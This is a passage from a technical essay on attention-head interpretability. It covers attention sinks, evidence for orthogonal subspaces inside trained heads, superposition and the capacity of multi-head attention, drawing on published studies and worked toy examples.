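Other heads have less clearly separated functions. In the successor head that Gould and colleagues studied, succession and acronyms could both apply at the same position. The same is true of induction and the indentation behaviour in head 1.4.

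Using the functions in different contexts also protects less against copying the wrong thing. "In" and "at" never occupy the same position, so the two skip-trigrams with "keep" never compete, but the bug remains because both attend to the same earlier token. To avoid the bug, the functions must also attend to different tokens, or at least to tokens that don't carry each other's information. The line-width head mostly meets this condition too, since each of its behaviours attends to a different kind of token. Normalisation still couples the functions in every context, because any change in the rest of the vector can change the vector's length.

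### Resting on the start token

At most positions in a text, a head may have none of its functions to perform. If all 100 positions in the invented example scored 0, each would get 1% of the attention, and the head would copy an average of everything in the text. Heads often avoid this by attending to the first token, which is a special start token in many models and has a small value vector that adds very little.

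Suppose the start token always scores 8, a real match scores 12 and every other token scores 0. When there is no match, the start token gets 97% of the attention. When there is one, the matching token gets 98%, so giving the head a default token to attend to takes very little attention away from a real match.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a softmax model must attend to the start token to solve a simple version of this task accurately. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. If it attended noticeably to ordinary tokens at a position without a trigger, it could output zero only by making their values nearly zero, and then it could not output their average at the trigger. As the error approaches zero, a model with a single softmax attention layer must therefore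 put nearly all its attention on the start token wherever there is no trigger. For deeper models, the proof guarantees this only at some position in at least one layer. A model whose attention weights need not add up to one can solve the task without using the start token.

Trained models contain heads that behave much like this. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that is active when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise inactive, attending to the start token. In the paper's example, the start token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) reports a head in Llama 2-7B that is active on code from GitHub but inactive on Wikipedia text.

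The start token switches the whole head on or off, rather than one function at a time. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) expresses this as an implicit gate. If the start token's value is close to zero, the head's output is approximately

$$h_i \approx (1 - A_{i,\text{start}}) \times \text{(weighted average over the other tokens)}$$

The start token's score also sets a threshold that every function in the head must clear. In the example, a second function whose matches scored 6 would get about 12% of the attention, because the start token would take most of the rest. Guo and colleagues found evidence consistent with a common threshold. In both a toy model and OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter language model, the start token's key gets nearly the same score from all ordinary tokens.

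The resting place seems to matter a great deal. Oskin took the attention that heads in Mistral-7B gave to their resting tokens and spread it evenly over the last 64 tokens. In the layers he tested, this did more damage than removing the head altogether. *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, a 2026 paper on a more efficient form of attention, describes adding an extra learned score to the softmax to give each head a built-in place to rest. It reports that this absorbed much of the resting attention in some heads, but others kept using the first token.

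However, a head that attends to the start token may not be idle. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of heavily attended token in image models. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, so attending to them did almost nothing. Others had value vectors of normal length, and heads copied the same information from them to many positions. The attention patterns looked alike, so a researcher has to check the value vector before concluding that a head is idle.

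A head that is idle at some positions doesn't necessarily have spare capacity for more functions. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention in the largest Llama 3.1 model (405 billion parameters) went to the start token in a typical prompt. They argue that this keeps information from different tokens from mixing too much. When they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change affected other tokens much more without the start token than with it. Adding functions that kept a head busy at more positions could therefore cause too much mixing, even if the functions never competed with one another.

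### When a model needs a second head

One head is not enough when two functions must attend to different tokens from the same position and later components need each result at a consistent strength. Larger value vectors could make up for a fixed loss of attention, but the loss varies with whether the other function is active and how strong its match is. Two heads have separate softmaxes, so each function could keep its attention weight of 0.97.

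A second head also helps when the current token should determine what to copy from an earlier one. One head could attend from "in" to "keep" and copy only "mind", while another attended from "at" to "keep" and copied only "bay", so neither would make a wrong phrase such as "keep in bay" more likely. A related conflict arises when what a head should copy depends on earlier tokens it isn't attending to. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* uses several heads together for this case.

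Whether a second head is worth its 64 dimensions depends on how often the conflict occurs and how much of it later layers can correct. Elhage and colleagues often saw skip-trigram bugs in their one-layer models, even though those models had several heads and no later layers to correct the errors. Training had evidently not assigned separate heads to every pair of conflicting phrases.

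## Evidence for separate subspaces inside trained heads

Orthogonal subspaces cannot stop two functions from competing for attention, but they could keep cross-terms out of a head's scores and keep the two functions' outputs separate. To find out whether trained heads use orthogonal subspaces, researchers have to examine weights and activations. Getting orthogonal directions from singular value decomposition or PCA is not evidence that they do, because both methods return orthogonal directions for any data, even random numbers. Researchers have to locate each function's subspace separately and then measure the angle between the two.

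A split imposed by the method can still be evidence about the model if its parts have separate effects, because the method does not guarantee that they will. For example, removing one direction might damage only the first of two behaviours, while removing another damages only the second. Inside a head, separate effects are also a better test than the angle between two functions' queries, because that angle depends on the basis. The clusters in the line-width head do not meet this standard, because a plot cannot show whether one behaviour would survive the removal of another.

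### Three directions in head 9.6

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) make the most direct claim that single heads run several computations in orthogonal directions. They applied singular value decomposition to the QK and OV circuits of every head in GPT-2 Small, and to the MLPs. For a QK circuit, this gives the 64 terms described earlier, each with a strength $\sigma_n$. They then multiplied every term's strength by a mask $m_n$, a number between 0, which removes the term, and 1, which leaves it unchanged.

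The model's own weights stayed fixed while Ahmad and colleagues trained the masks to minimise

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, p_m) + \lambda \sum_n m_n$$

The first part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the original model, $p$, and those of the masked model, $p_m$. The second part adds a penalty for every direction that stays switched on, and $\lambda$ sets the size of that penalty. The mask is therefore trained to reproduce the model's behaviour on one task with as few directions as possible.

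Removing a direction entirely can disrupt later layers, because their inputs then differ from those in training. Ahmad and colleagues therefore replaced the masked-out share of each direction in the OV circuits and MLPs with activity from a slightly altered prompt that has a different answer. A direction keeps a high mask value only if its information about the original prompt matters. They did not do this for the QK circuits, because one softmax would have had to combine scores from two prompts.

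They trained masks for three tasks. The first is the task about John and Mary, the second asks for a number greater than the one given in the text, and the third asks for whichever of "he" or "she" matches a name.

| Task | Directions kept | Divergence from full model | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater number | 4.8% | 0.23 | not applicable | 0.33 |
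| Gender pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

A small share of the directions preserves most of the behaviour on two of the tasks. The result for the greater-number task is much weaker, with an exact-match score of 0.33. Ahmad and colleagues also report that the learned masks stayed closer to the original model than masks that kept the strongest directions or random ones. This comparison is a useful control for the choice of directions, but all the candidates came from the same decomposition, so it does not show that singular vectors divide a head better than another set of axes would.

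Ahmad and colleagues then looked closely at head 9.6, one of the name movers in the John and Mary task. They picked directions with high masks and measured how strongly different tokens registered along each one:

- **S1**, the strongest direction, gives the first token of the text an extremely high value and every other token a negligible or negative one.
- **S7** separates names from actions. Names averaged +3.52 and action words −4.44. In "Jerry and Mary went to the school", for example, "Jerry" had +2.87 and "went" had −4.33.
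- **S28** also responds to names, often more strongly at the first mention. One "Kevin" had a value of 5.22 and a later one 2.07, while words such as "the" and "of" stayed low.

They conclude that the head performs several independent computations through orthogonal directions. The method makes these directions orthogonal, so the evidence for independence has to come from what each direction does, and that evidence is mostly descriptive. Values that differ between names and verbs show that a direction carries that distinction, but not what the head would lose if the direction were removed.

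The three roles also look like parts of one job. A name mover has to find names, ignore verbs and attend to the first token when there is nothing to copy. The single rule "attend to a name if one is relevant, otherwise to the first token" would need something like all three directions. S7 and S28 respond to the same tokens, so their values may rise and fall together even though the directions are orthogonal. Under the definition of a function used here, the result explains in more detail how one function works and shows no clear sign of a second. The analysis also used prompts from the task that gave the head its label, so it had little chance of revealing an unrelated function.

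The pronoun task provides one stronger causal result. Ahmad and colleagues found directions in the model's output that favour "he" or "she", and changing the activity along them flipped the predicted pronoun every time, so a single direction can control a prediction. But choosing between "he" and "she" is again one function, and the test did not involve the three roles in head 9.6. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully established what each direction causes. They add that their masks can only turn the given singular vectors up or down, so the method could struggle to isolate a computation that lies at an angle to those vectors.

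### When singular vectors match real features

Singular vectors would be better evidence if training tended to line them up with the features a head uses. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied when this happens, using a toy model in which they could see both the features and the head's weights. Each token is a sum of features, and the model learns the direction of every feature. The model is trained both to recover which features a token contains and to attend when a chosen feature in the query is paired with a chosen feature in the key.

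In a model with 20 features in 10 dimensions and no attention head, the features formed ten pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When a head was added that had to match one feature with another, those two features became orthogonal to all the others, and the head's QK circuit developed one large singular value whose directions matched the two features. In a larger model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to match 20 pairs, and the singular directions again lined up with the features.

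The training objective penalised interference, but nothing required the features to be orthogonal, so the toy model learned this orthogonality in training. The conditions were favourable, though, because the 40 features that the head used could all fit at right angles in 50 dimensions. Franco and colleagues also gave the 20 pairs different target strengths, since singular vectors of equal strength can mix. The toy head only produced attention weights, so the experiment could not show how separate functions would share an OV circuit.

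Their first theorem shows why a singular vector can still mislead. For a head that detects a single pair, the query-side singular vector after training is proportional to

$$\Sigma_X^{-1} x_1, \qquad \Sigma_X = X X^\top$$

where $x_1$ is the feature of interest and the columns of $X$ are all the features that can occur in the query. If the features spread evenly in every direction, this vector points exactly along $x_1$. Otherwise it need not. Take an invented case with just two features, $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (1, 1)$, which are 45 degrees apart. Then

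$$\Sigma_X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_X^{-1} x_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular vector is at right angles to $x_2$ and 45 degrees from $x_1$, the feature it detects. It is the corrected reading direction from the leaning pole example, and a researcher who mistook it for the feature itself would get the geometry wrong.

In real language models the features are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested an indirect prediction. If a head's singular vectors match its features, only a few terms in the decomposition should account for the score when the head attends to a token. They found evidence of this in GPT-2 and Pythia. This evidence makes Ahmad and colleagues' approach more reasonable, but a score made of a few terms could come from one function as easily as from several.

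### Six dimensions for adding a number

In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe much more precisely what a head's dimensions carry. They gave Llama-3-8B five examples of adding the same unstated number, such as 4 → 11 and 20 → 27, followed by a new number. In this case, the model had to infer that it should add 7. The added number, $k$, ranged from 1 to 30.

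The model has 1,024 heads, each of dimension 128. To find the heads that matter for adding $k$, the researchers recorded each head's average output for every $k$. They then added a weighted sum of these outputs to the residual stream of a prompt without examples, and learned weights that made the model add the right number. This procedure identified 33 heads. Further tests narrowed these to three, two in layer 15 and one in layer 13. Together, the outputs of these three heads gave an accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.87 for the model on ordinary prompts with examples.

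Hu and colleagues also tested the three heads on ordinary prompts. They replaced the heads' outputs with an average over all values of $k$, which removed their information about the added number and lowered accuracy from 0.87 to 0.43. When they did the same to 20 random trios from the other 30 heads, accuracy stayed at 0.86 or more in 95% of cases.

The researchers then applied PCA to each head's 30 average outputs, one for each $k$. Six directions accounted for 97% of the variance, and keeping only those six in each of the three heads lowered accuracy from 0.79 to 0.76. A six-dimensional subspace is very small for a head with 128 dimensions, but PCA on 30 points can find at most 29 directions of variation.

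Some values within the six dimensions rose and fell regularly as $k$ increased. Hu and colleagues looked for combinations of the six directions that followed pure waves, and found waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. The first four carry the units digit. For example, the wave of period 2 shows whether $k$ is odd or even, and a number's parity and its remainder after division by 5 together determine its units digit. The two slower waves carry the rough size of $k$, and so its tens digit.

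For the head with the largest effect, the researchers tested the four-dimensional part for the units digit by keeping only that part, and separately by removing it. When they kept only that part, the model often gave the wrong answer but usually got the units digit right. When they removed it, errors in the units digit became common and accounted for almost all the wrong answers. The first result is good evidence of a separate effect, because the units digit usually stayed correct without the part that carries size. The second is weaker evidence of separation, because an answer with a wrong units digit may also have a wrong tens digit.

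Hu and colleagues describe the directions for the waves as orthogonal. PCA made the original six axes orthogonal, but the wave directions came from a linear transformation fitted afterwards, which does not have to preserve right angles. The separate effect of the units part is therefore stronger evidence for separate subspaces than its geometry.

The head also copies the units and tens for one purpose, as components of a single number, so they are not two functions. Hu and colleagues traced most of this information to the answer in each example, such as the 11 in 4 → 11. Both parts therefore arrive from the same positions through the same attention weights, and sharing one softmax creates no conflict between them.

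The study establishes that a real head in a large model can do something fairly complicated with a few of its dimensions. The remaining dimensions could serve other functions, but Hu and colleagues did not study the three heads on other kinds of text, so we do not know whether those dimensions do.

### Independent factors in the residual stream

In a language model, nobody knows in advance which functions are independent. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Transformers learn factored representations* by generating their own training data. They ran five random processes in parallel and combined the outputs into single tokens.

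Three of the processes were of a type called Mess3. The research organisation Simplex (2025) describes Mess3 as having three hidden states and producing strings such as ABABCAB. An observer who sees only the letters can never be sure of the hidden state, but can keep a running estimate of the three states' probabilities. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) plots each estimate as a point in a triangle whose corners represent the three states. Two dimensions are enough because the probabilities add up to one.

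The other two processes, called Bloch Walks, also need two dimensions each but use four symbols. There are $3^3 \times 4^2 = 432$ possible combinations, and each became one token. The model received only the token, with nothing to indicate that it stood for five separate symbols.

Such data has two natural representations. A joint representation tracks every combination of the five hidden states, which takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions. A factored representation stores five separate estimates in orthogonal subspaces, which takes $5 \times 2 = 10$ dimensions. The factored representation loses no information because the processes ran independently.

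Four-layer transformers learned the factored representation. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the residual stream, whereas the joint representation would have needed 135. The main models had a residual stream of 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint representation. But models with 480 dimensions gave similar results, so lack of space was not the reason the models learned the factored representation.

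Shai and colleagues checked the angles between subspaces by varying the symbols of each of the five processes in turn, holding the other four fixed, and using PCA to find the subspace in which the activations moved. PCA makes the directions within each subspace orthogonal, but it does not force the five subspaces to be orthogonal to one another. At the start of training, the subspaces overlapped heavily. By the end, their dimensions added up to 14, while all the activations together took up 12. The two numbers should be equal if the subspaces are perfectly orthogonal, so Shai and colleagues call the orthogonality approximate. Overlap between pairs of processes fell markedly in the first two dimensions of each subspace, the two that theory requires.

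This is the clearest case of researchers finding orthogonal subspaces instead of imposing them. Weight decay cannot explain the result, because the training did not use any. However, the result concerns the residual stream, and attention heads do not create the separation in these models. It was already present in the token embeddings, before any head had acted, and recurrent networks, which have no attention heads, also showed it in part.

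The result also depends on the data. When the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones, the five estimates were no longer independent, and a factored representation lost useful information. Models still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions early in training, then gradually used more dimensions if there was enough noise. Features of ordinary text are rarely independent, so language models may have less reason to keep them at exact right angles.

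### Searching for subspaces in GPT-2

Researchers cannot hold four processes fixed in a language model when they don't know what its processes are. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2026) developed a way to search for subspaces without labels. The method rotates the activations, divides the rotated coordinates into groups and treats each group as a subspace. It then adjusts the rotation to bring each activation as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within each subspace.

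The room with a floor and a vertical edge shows why this works. Suppose every point combines one of three arrows on the floor with one of two heights. From above, all the points fall on three lines, so each has close neighbours. If the split wrongly groups one floor direction with height, the points scatter over a whole plane and the distances between neighbours grow. During training, the method also estimates how much information two subspaces share, and merges them if they share too much.

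Huang and Hahn first tested the method on a small network that stored 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20, with at most one active in each group at a time. The network learned to put the groups in orthogonal subspaces, and the method recovered these subspaces almost perfectly.

For GPT-2 Small, the researchers used five pieces of information that earlier research had located in the model, such as the previous token or the last two digits of a year. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with contents from a prompt where that information was different, and measured the effect. Ideally, a single subspace should carry all of a given piece of information. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every subspace has the same effect and approaches 1 when one subspace accounts for the whole effect.

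The subspaces found by the search scored 0.71 on average over several versions of the measure. Subspaces built by grouping sparse autoencoder features scored 0.56, two arrangements based on PCA scored 0.38 and 0.32, and a random rotation scored 0.21. The random rotation is a useful control because its subspaces are just as orthogonal. Its low score indicates that orthogonality alone does not make subspaces meaningful, and that the search picked up real structure in the activations. On the unadjusted measure, however, grouped autoencoder features did better than the searched subspaces on two of the five tests.

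The search considers only rotations, so the subspaces it finds are always orthogonal. It can show that some orthogonal divisions are much better than others, but not that an orthogonal division is better than a non-orthogonal one. It also works on the residual stream, so it provides no direct evidence about the inside of a head. Huang and Hahn suggest using a model's weights to identify which subspaces each head reads from and writes to, which could show whether a head handles several kinds of information. Running the search on a head's queries would be less straightforward, because the distances between queries depend on the basis.

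### Separate factors, shared heads

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* uses data generated by parallel processes like those of Shai and colleagues. In that setting, a single head could serve several factors, because only the heads' combined contribution to each factor mattered. Heads therefore may not divide up by factor, even if the model keeps independent factors in orthogonal subspaces.

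In a simplified case, suppose head $h$ copies factor $n$'s information with strength $c_{h,n}$, which depends on its OV circuit. Together, the heads carry that information from position $j$ to position $i$ with the weight

$$E^{(n)}_{ij} = \sum_h c_{h,n}\, A^{h}_{ij}$$

The invented numbers below show how two heads can serve two factors when neither head matches either factor.

| | Weight on first earlier position | Weight on second earlier position |
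|---|---|---|
| Head 1's attention | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Head 2's attention | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Factor A: 0.5 × head 1 + 0.5 × head 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Factor B: 1.5 × head 1 − 0.5 × head 2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Factor B takes information only from the first position, although both heads attend to both positions. Someone who looked at each head separately would probably miss this. The study therefore introduces effective subspace attention, a measure that combines the attention patterns with what the OV circuits write into a factor's subspace. It recovers a clear pattern for each factor even when the individual heads look uninterpretable.

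Because each factor has its own subspace, a head's OV circuit can copy factor A and factor B with different strengths or opposite signs. But heads can share the factors exactly only if their attention patterns can combine into the pattern required to copy each factor.

Adam Shai had registered a prediction about when this would happen. He planned for Simplex to train transformers on two independent Mess3 processes and expected the number of heads to depend on one eigenvalue of each process, $\lambda$, which determines how quickly old evidence fades. A token $t$ positions back should count in proportion to $\lambda^t$, so with $\lambda = 0.7$ each step back reduces its weight by 30%. A negative $\lambda$ makes the sign of the weight alternate with distance.

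| $\lambda$ of the two processes | Heads predicted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 1 | Both need the same pattern |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 2 | Each needs its own rate of fading |
| 0.7 and −0.3 | 3 | Attention weights cannot be negative, so the alternating process needs two heads |
| 0.7 and −0.7 | 2 | The processes agree at even distances and have opposite signs at odd ones |

In the last case, one head could cover the even distances and another the odd ones. Both heads would then serve both processes, because the first process would add their contributions and the second would subtract one from the other.

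The first case shows that a head's functions can be hard to count. One head would update two independent processes and keep their information in separate subspaces, but the single rule "copy everything, with weights that fade by 30% per step" describes it completely. The more easily two factors can share an attention pattern, the weaker the case for counting them as two functions of the head.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* supports Shai's idea that the eigenvalues matter, but the number of heads and the course of training matter too. His count of three heads for eigenvalues 0.7 and −0.3 also looks too strict, because heads can be combined. Suppose one head attends to the token $t$ positions back in proportion to $0.7^t$, and another in proportion to $0.7^t + (-0.3)^t$. For the current token and the three before it, the second pattern is 2, 0.4, 0.58 and about 0.32, and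 it stays positive at every greater distance. Subtracting the first pattern from the second gives the alternating pattern, $(-0.3)^t$. Away from the start of a text, the softmax only rescales each pattern by a nearly constant factor, so two heads could in principle be enough, though training might not find that solution.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) presents a simplified theoretical model that is consistent with a role for training. In this model, no head specialises early in training. Different heads then align with different hidden directions in the data, one after another. A trained model might therefore contain shared heads partly because training stopped before they had specialised.

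Orthogonal factors in the residual stream are therefore weak evidence about the heads that update them. A head that looks uninterpretable may have several functions, or it may carry out part of a single function that other heads complete. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports parts that span several heads, which suggests that the second explanation is possible.

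## Why superposition can make exact orthogonality unnecessary

Orthogonal subspaces make the cross-terms between two functions exactly zero, but a head may not need exact zeros. Training optimizes predictions, and a small cross-term that barely changes where the head attends hardly affects them. If small cross-terms do so little harm, a head could hold more functions than would fit in orthogonal subspaces of its 64 dimensions, using the loosest of the three grades of separation described earlier.

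Superposition can make exact orthogonality unnecessary only if the head's vectors have room for many nearly orthogonal directions, only a few functions are active at once, and the softmax keeps small wrong scores from drawing much attention. Each condition holds only to a limited extent.

### Room for nearly orthogonal directions

An $n$-dimensional space can hold at most $n$ mutually orthogonal directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that the maximum grows exponentially with $n$ if the cosine between any two directions only has to stay below a small limit $\epsilon$.

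A random construction shows why. Choose $N$ directions by tossing a coin for the sign of each coordinate. A standard inequality limits the chance that any two of them break the limit:

$$P(|\cos\theta| > \epsilon) \le 2e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}$$

There are fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, so the expected number of bad pairs is less than $N^2 e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}$. If $N$ is at most $e^{n\epsilon^2/4}$, the expected number is less than one, so at least one choice of $N$ directions has no bad pairs.

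The bound guarantees many directions only when there are many dimensions. With a cosine limit of 0.25, it guarantees about 163,000 directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream, but fewer than 3 in a head's 64 dimensions. The bound is only a minimum, and better arrangements exist. For example, a construction from coding theory fits 2,112 directions into 64 dimensions with no cosine above 1/8.

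The squared cosine of two random directions in $n$ dimensions averages $1/n$, so the typical cosine in a head's 64-dimensional internal space is 1/8, which is an angle of about 83 degrees. In the residual stream, the typical cosine is about 1/28. Features placed at random in a head's internal space therefore interfere with each other more than they would in the stream.

### What the softmax does with small wrong scores

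In the invented example with years and line breaks, the matching position scored 8, each of the 99 other positions scored 0, and the match got 0.97 of the attention. Suppose instead that the keys at those 99 positions have the same length as the matching key but point in random directions. Each of those positions then scores 8 times a random cosine, which is typically about 1 above or below zero.

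If these scores follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $e^s$ is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, or about 1.65 for $\sigma = 1$. Replacing the sum over the 99 positions with its expected value gives the match a share of

$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + 99\,e^{1/2}} \approx \frac{2981}{2981 + 163} \approx 0.95$$

So random directions reduce the attention on the match by only about two percentage points. The reduction grows quickly when the query contains several active features of the same strength, because each adds its own random error to every non-matching score.

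| Active query features | Typical wrong score | Average of $e^s$ at a wrong position | Attention on the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, exact orthogonality | 0 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 3 | 90 | 0.25 |

These figures are only an illustration. The calculation fixes the match's own score at 8, although the other active features would shift it too, and ignores any matches those features have in the text. With nine features, a few rare but very high wrong scores make up most of the expected sum, so the match would usually get more than 0.25, and occasionally much less.

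Because of the softmax, a head can also tolerate large negative cross-terms much better than large positive ones. If a non-matching position scores −4 when it should score 0, its weight relative to the match falls by a factor of about 55, which hardly matters because the weight was already small. If it scores +4, that weight rises by the same factor.

However, this protects only the choice of where to attend. If the head attends to several positions, it mixes their values, and the features in those values still interfere. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) isolates this problem in a single head, with between one and eight features per dimension in the value space. A linear readout must recover which of 16 relevant features were present. In one condition, each key is a random tag that carries no information about the item's content. The softmax then has no basis for filtering out irrelevant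 items, so the head has to spread its attention over relevant and irrelevant items alike, and only the value pathway can remove the interference.

### Alternating and simultaneous interference

Nanda distinguishes two kinds of interference between features A and B that share a direction. In alternating interference, only one is present, and the model has to avoid treating it as the other. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and the model has to recover both. If the features are independent and each occurs with a small probability $p$, alternating interference has a probability of about $2p$ and simultaneous interference $p^2$. For features that each occur at 1% of positions, these probabilities are about 2% and 0.01%.

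This is why rare features can share dimensions with little effect on attention. In the table, when a query has one active feature, the only interference is alternating, and the match still gets 0.95 of the attention. The match loses most of its attention only when many features are active together.

But interference can be frequent in a head with many functions, even if any given pair of functions is rarely active together. If each function applies independently at 1% of positions, a head with 200 functions has an average of two active per position, and a head with 900 has an average of nine. Adding functions therefore makes simultaneous interference more common, even if each new function is as rare as the old ones.

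### Fifty thousand tokens in 64 dimensions

Nanda's strongest case involves a head with only one function. An induction head copies whichever token it attends to, so its value vector has to identify one of about 50,000 tokens using 64 numbers, too few to give each token its own direction at right angles to the rest. Nanda expects the model's final softmax, which turns scores for possible next tokens into probabilities, to be part of the solution. If copying "cat" also slightly raises the scores of many unrelated words, that softmax can keep their probabilities low.

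The same problem arises when an induction head matches tokens. If 50,000 tokens had random directions in a 64-dimensional key space, a token's nearest neighbour would have a cosine of about 0.5 with it. If the matching token scored 8, that neighbour would score 4 and get 1/55 as much attention. Most of the 50,000 tokens do not occur in a given text, so they get no attention. Real token vectors are not random, and similar words may lie much closer together, but the example shows that a head can distinguish far more tokens than it has dimensions.

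Tokens are an especially easy case because each position holds exactly one. In principle, a head could match identical tokens using only two dimensions. It could place all 50,000 tokens at equal intervals around a circle, and every token's query would score highest with its own key. But neighbouring tokens would be so close that the scores would have to reach hundreds of millions before the softmax could clearly separate them. A query that combined two tokens would also point somewhere between them, possibly at a third. With more dimensions, a head can use moderate scores and handle several features at once.

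The token example shows that superposition lets features within one function share dimensions, but different functions could still occupy exactly orthogonal subspaces. For example, an induction function could pack all its tokens into 50 dimensions and leave the other 14, orthogonal to those, for a few skip-trigrams.

Nanda also conjectures that a model could have directions that indicate the type of text, such as news or Python code, and reuse the same subspace for the features specific to each type. Text tends to fall clearly into one type, so news features and Python features would rarely be active together.

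This could work well inside a head, because its queries and keys come from the same text. A function for Python code and a function for news articles could use exactly the same query and key dimensions and rarely interfere. Later components could use the features for the type of text to interpret the head's output. The functions would then not need orthogonal subspaces, or even nearly orthogonal ones. The head in Llama 2-7B that is active on code but not on Wikipedia text suggests that some behaviours depend on text type. But Nanda offered the idea as speculation, and the two functions would no longer be separated in a news article that quotes Python code.

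### Sparsity and importance in toy models

The toy models of 2022 show when training chooses to share dimensions. Each model receives a list of features $x$, compresses it into a smaller space and tries to recover it:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature is absent with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance, which weights its recovery error in the loss. These models have no attention, but Nanda regards queries, keys and values as the same kind of bottleneck, because they also compress existing features into a small space.

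With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the model stored depended on how sparse they were. When all the features were usually present, the model gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stored the four most important in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. A purely linear model never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions, so the ReLU is essential.

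Elhage and colleagues explain the results as a balance between the benefit of representing a feature and the harm from interference. The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The model can ignore one feature, or store both in opposite directions. Storing both works perfectly when only one feature is present, since the ReLU removes the negative signal for the other, but fails when both are present because the two signals partly cancel.

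The table gives the average loss for these options, calculated from the set-up. The first feature always has an importance of 1, and the lowest loss in each row is in bold.

| Chance that each feature is present | Importance of second feature | Ignore second | Ignore first | Store both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | **0.010** | 0.104 | 0.046 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.104 | 0.104 | **0.083** |
| 50% | 10 | 1.042 | **0.104** | 0.458 |
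| 5% | 0.1 | 0.0016 | 0.0160 | **0.0005** |
| 5% | 1 | 0.0160 | 0.0160 | **0.0008** |
| 5% | 10 | 0.1604 | 0.0160 | **0.0046** |

When two features differ in importance and both are common, a model does better if the more important one has its own dimension. When both are rare, it does better if they share a dimension, even if one is ten times as important as the other. The trained models switched abruptly between these arrangements, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change.

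Larger models often combined the two strategies by dividing features into groups that occupied orthogonal subspaces and using superposition only within each group. Features in different groups then could not interfere. Something similar could happen in an attention head, with a few groups of functions in orthogonal subspaces and overlapping directions within each subspace.

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. Attention heads also differ from the toy models, in which the ReLU acts on each recovered feature separately. In a head, the softmax compares whole positions after the head has added up the matches at each one. The head can therefore discard a weak position, but it cannot discard one weak match within a position and keep another.

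### How many relations fit in the query-key circuit

Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, analyses attention directly. His task has $m$ items and a fixed list of $m'$ relations, each meaning that one item should attend to another. Given any selection of the items, an attention layer must find every listed relation between them and no others. Adler asks how large the layer's total key dimension $D_K$ (the number of heads multiplied by the head dimension) must be to do this.

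Adler proves that, up to a constant factor, $D_K$ must be at least

$$\frac{m'}{d_{\text{model}}} \log \frac{m^2}{m'}$$

where $d_{\text{model}}$ is the length of the residual-stream vector. The simplest version of the proof counts information. The weights have to specify which of all the possible lists of relations the layer should follow, and each key dimension adds only $2d_{\text{model}}$ weights. A longer residual-stream vector therefore allows each key dimension to store more.

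This limit is much looser than one relation per dimension. For a head of dimension 64 that reads from a 768-dimensional stream, the product $D_K\, d_{\text{model}}$ is 49,152. The constant and the logarithm make the actual limit uncertain, but the bound does not restrict the head to 64 relations.

The bound applies to arbitrary lists of relations, and a regular rule can require far less information. Specifying an arbitrary assignment that gives each of 50,000 tokens a different target takes about 708,000 bits. The query and key matrices of one GPT-2 Small head have 98,304 weights, so each weight would have to store about 7 bits. Induction applies the same rule to every token, so the head doesn't have to store such a list. It can use similar projections for queries and keys, so that a token matches itself.

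### Why more heads reduce interference

Adler also gives constructions that come close to the bound. They use several heads, even when every item has only one target and the layer never needs to attend to two places at once.

The reason is that the vectors for $m$ items overlap when $m$ is larger than $d_{\text{model}}$. In his construction, each head first tries to work out which item it is reading, but the result also contains traces of other items. A head that is responsible for $B$ targets picks up noise of roughly

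$$\frac{B}{d_{\text{model}}} \sqrt{d_k \log m}$$

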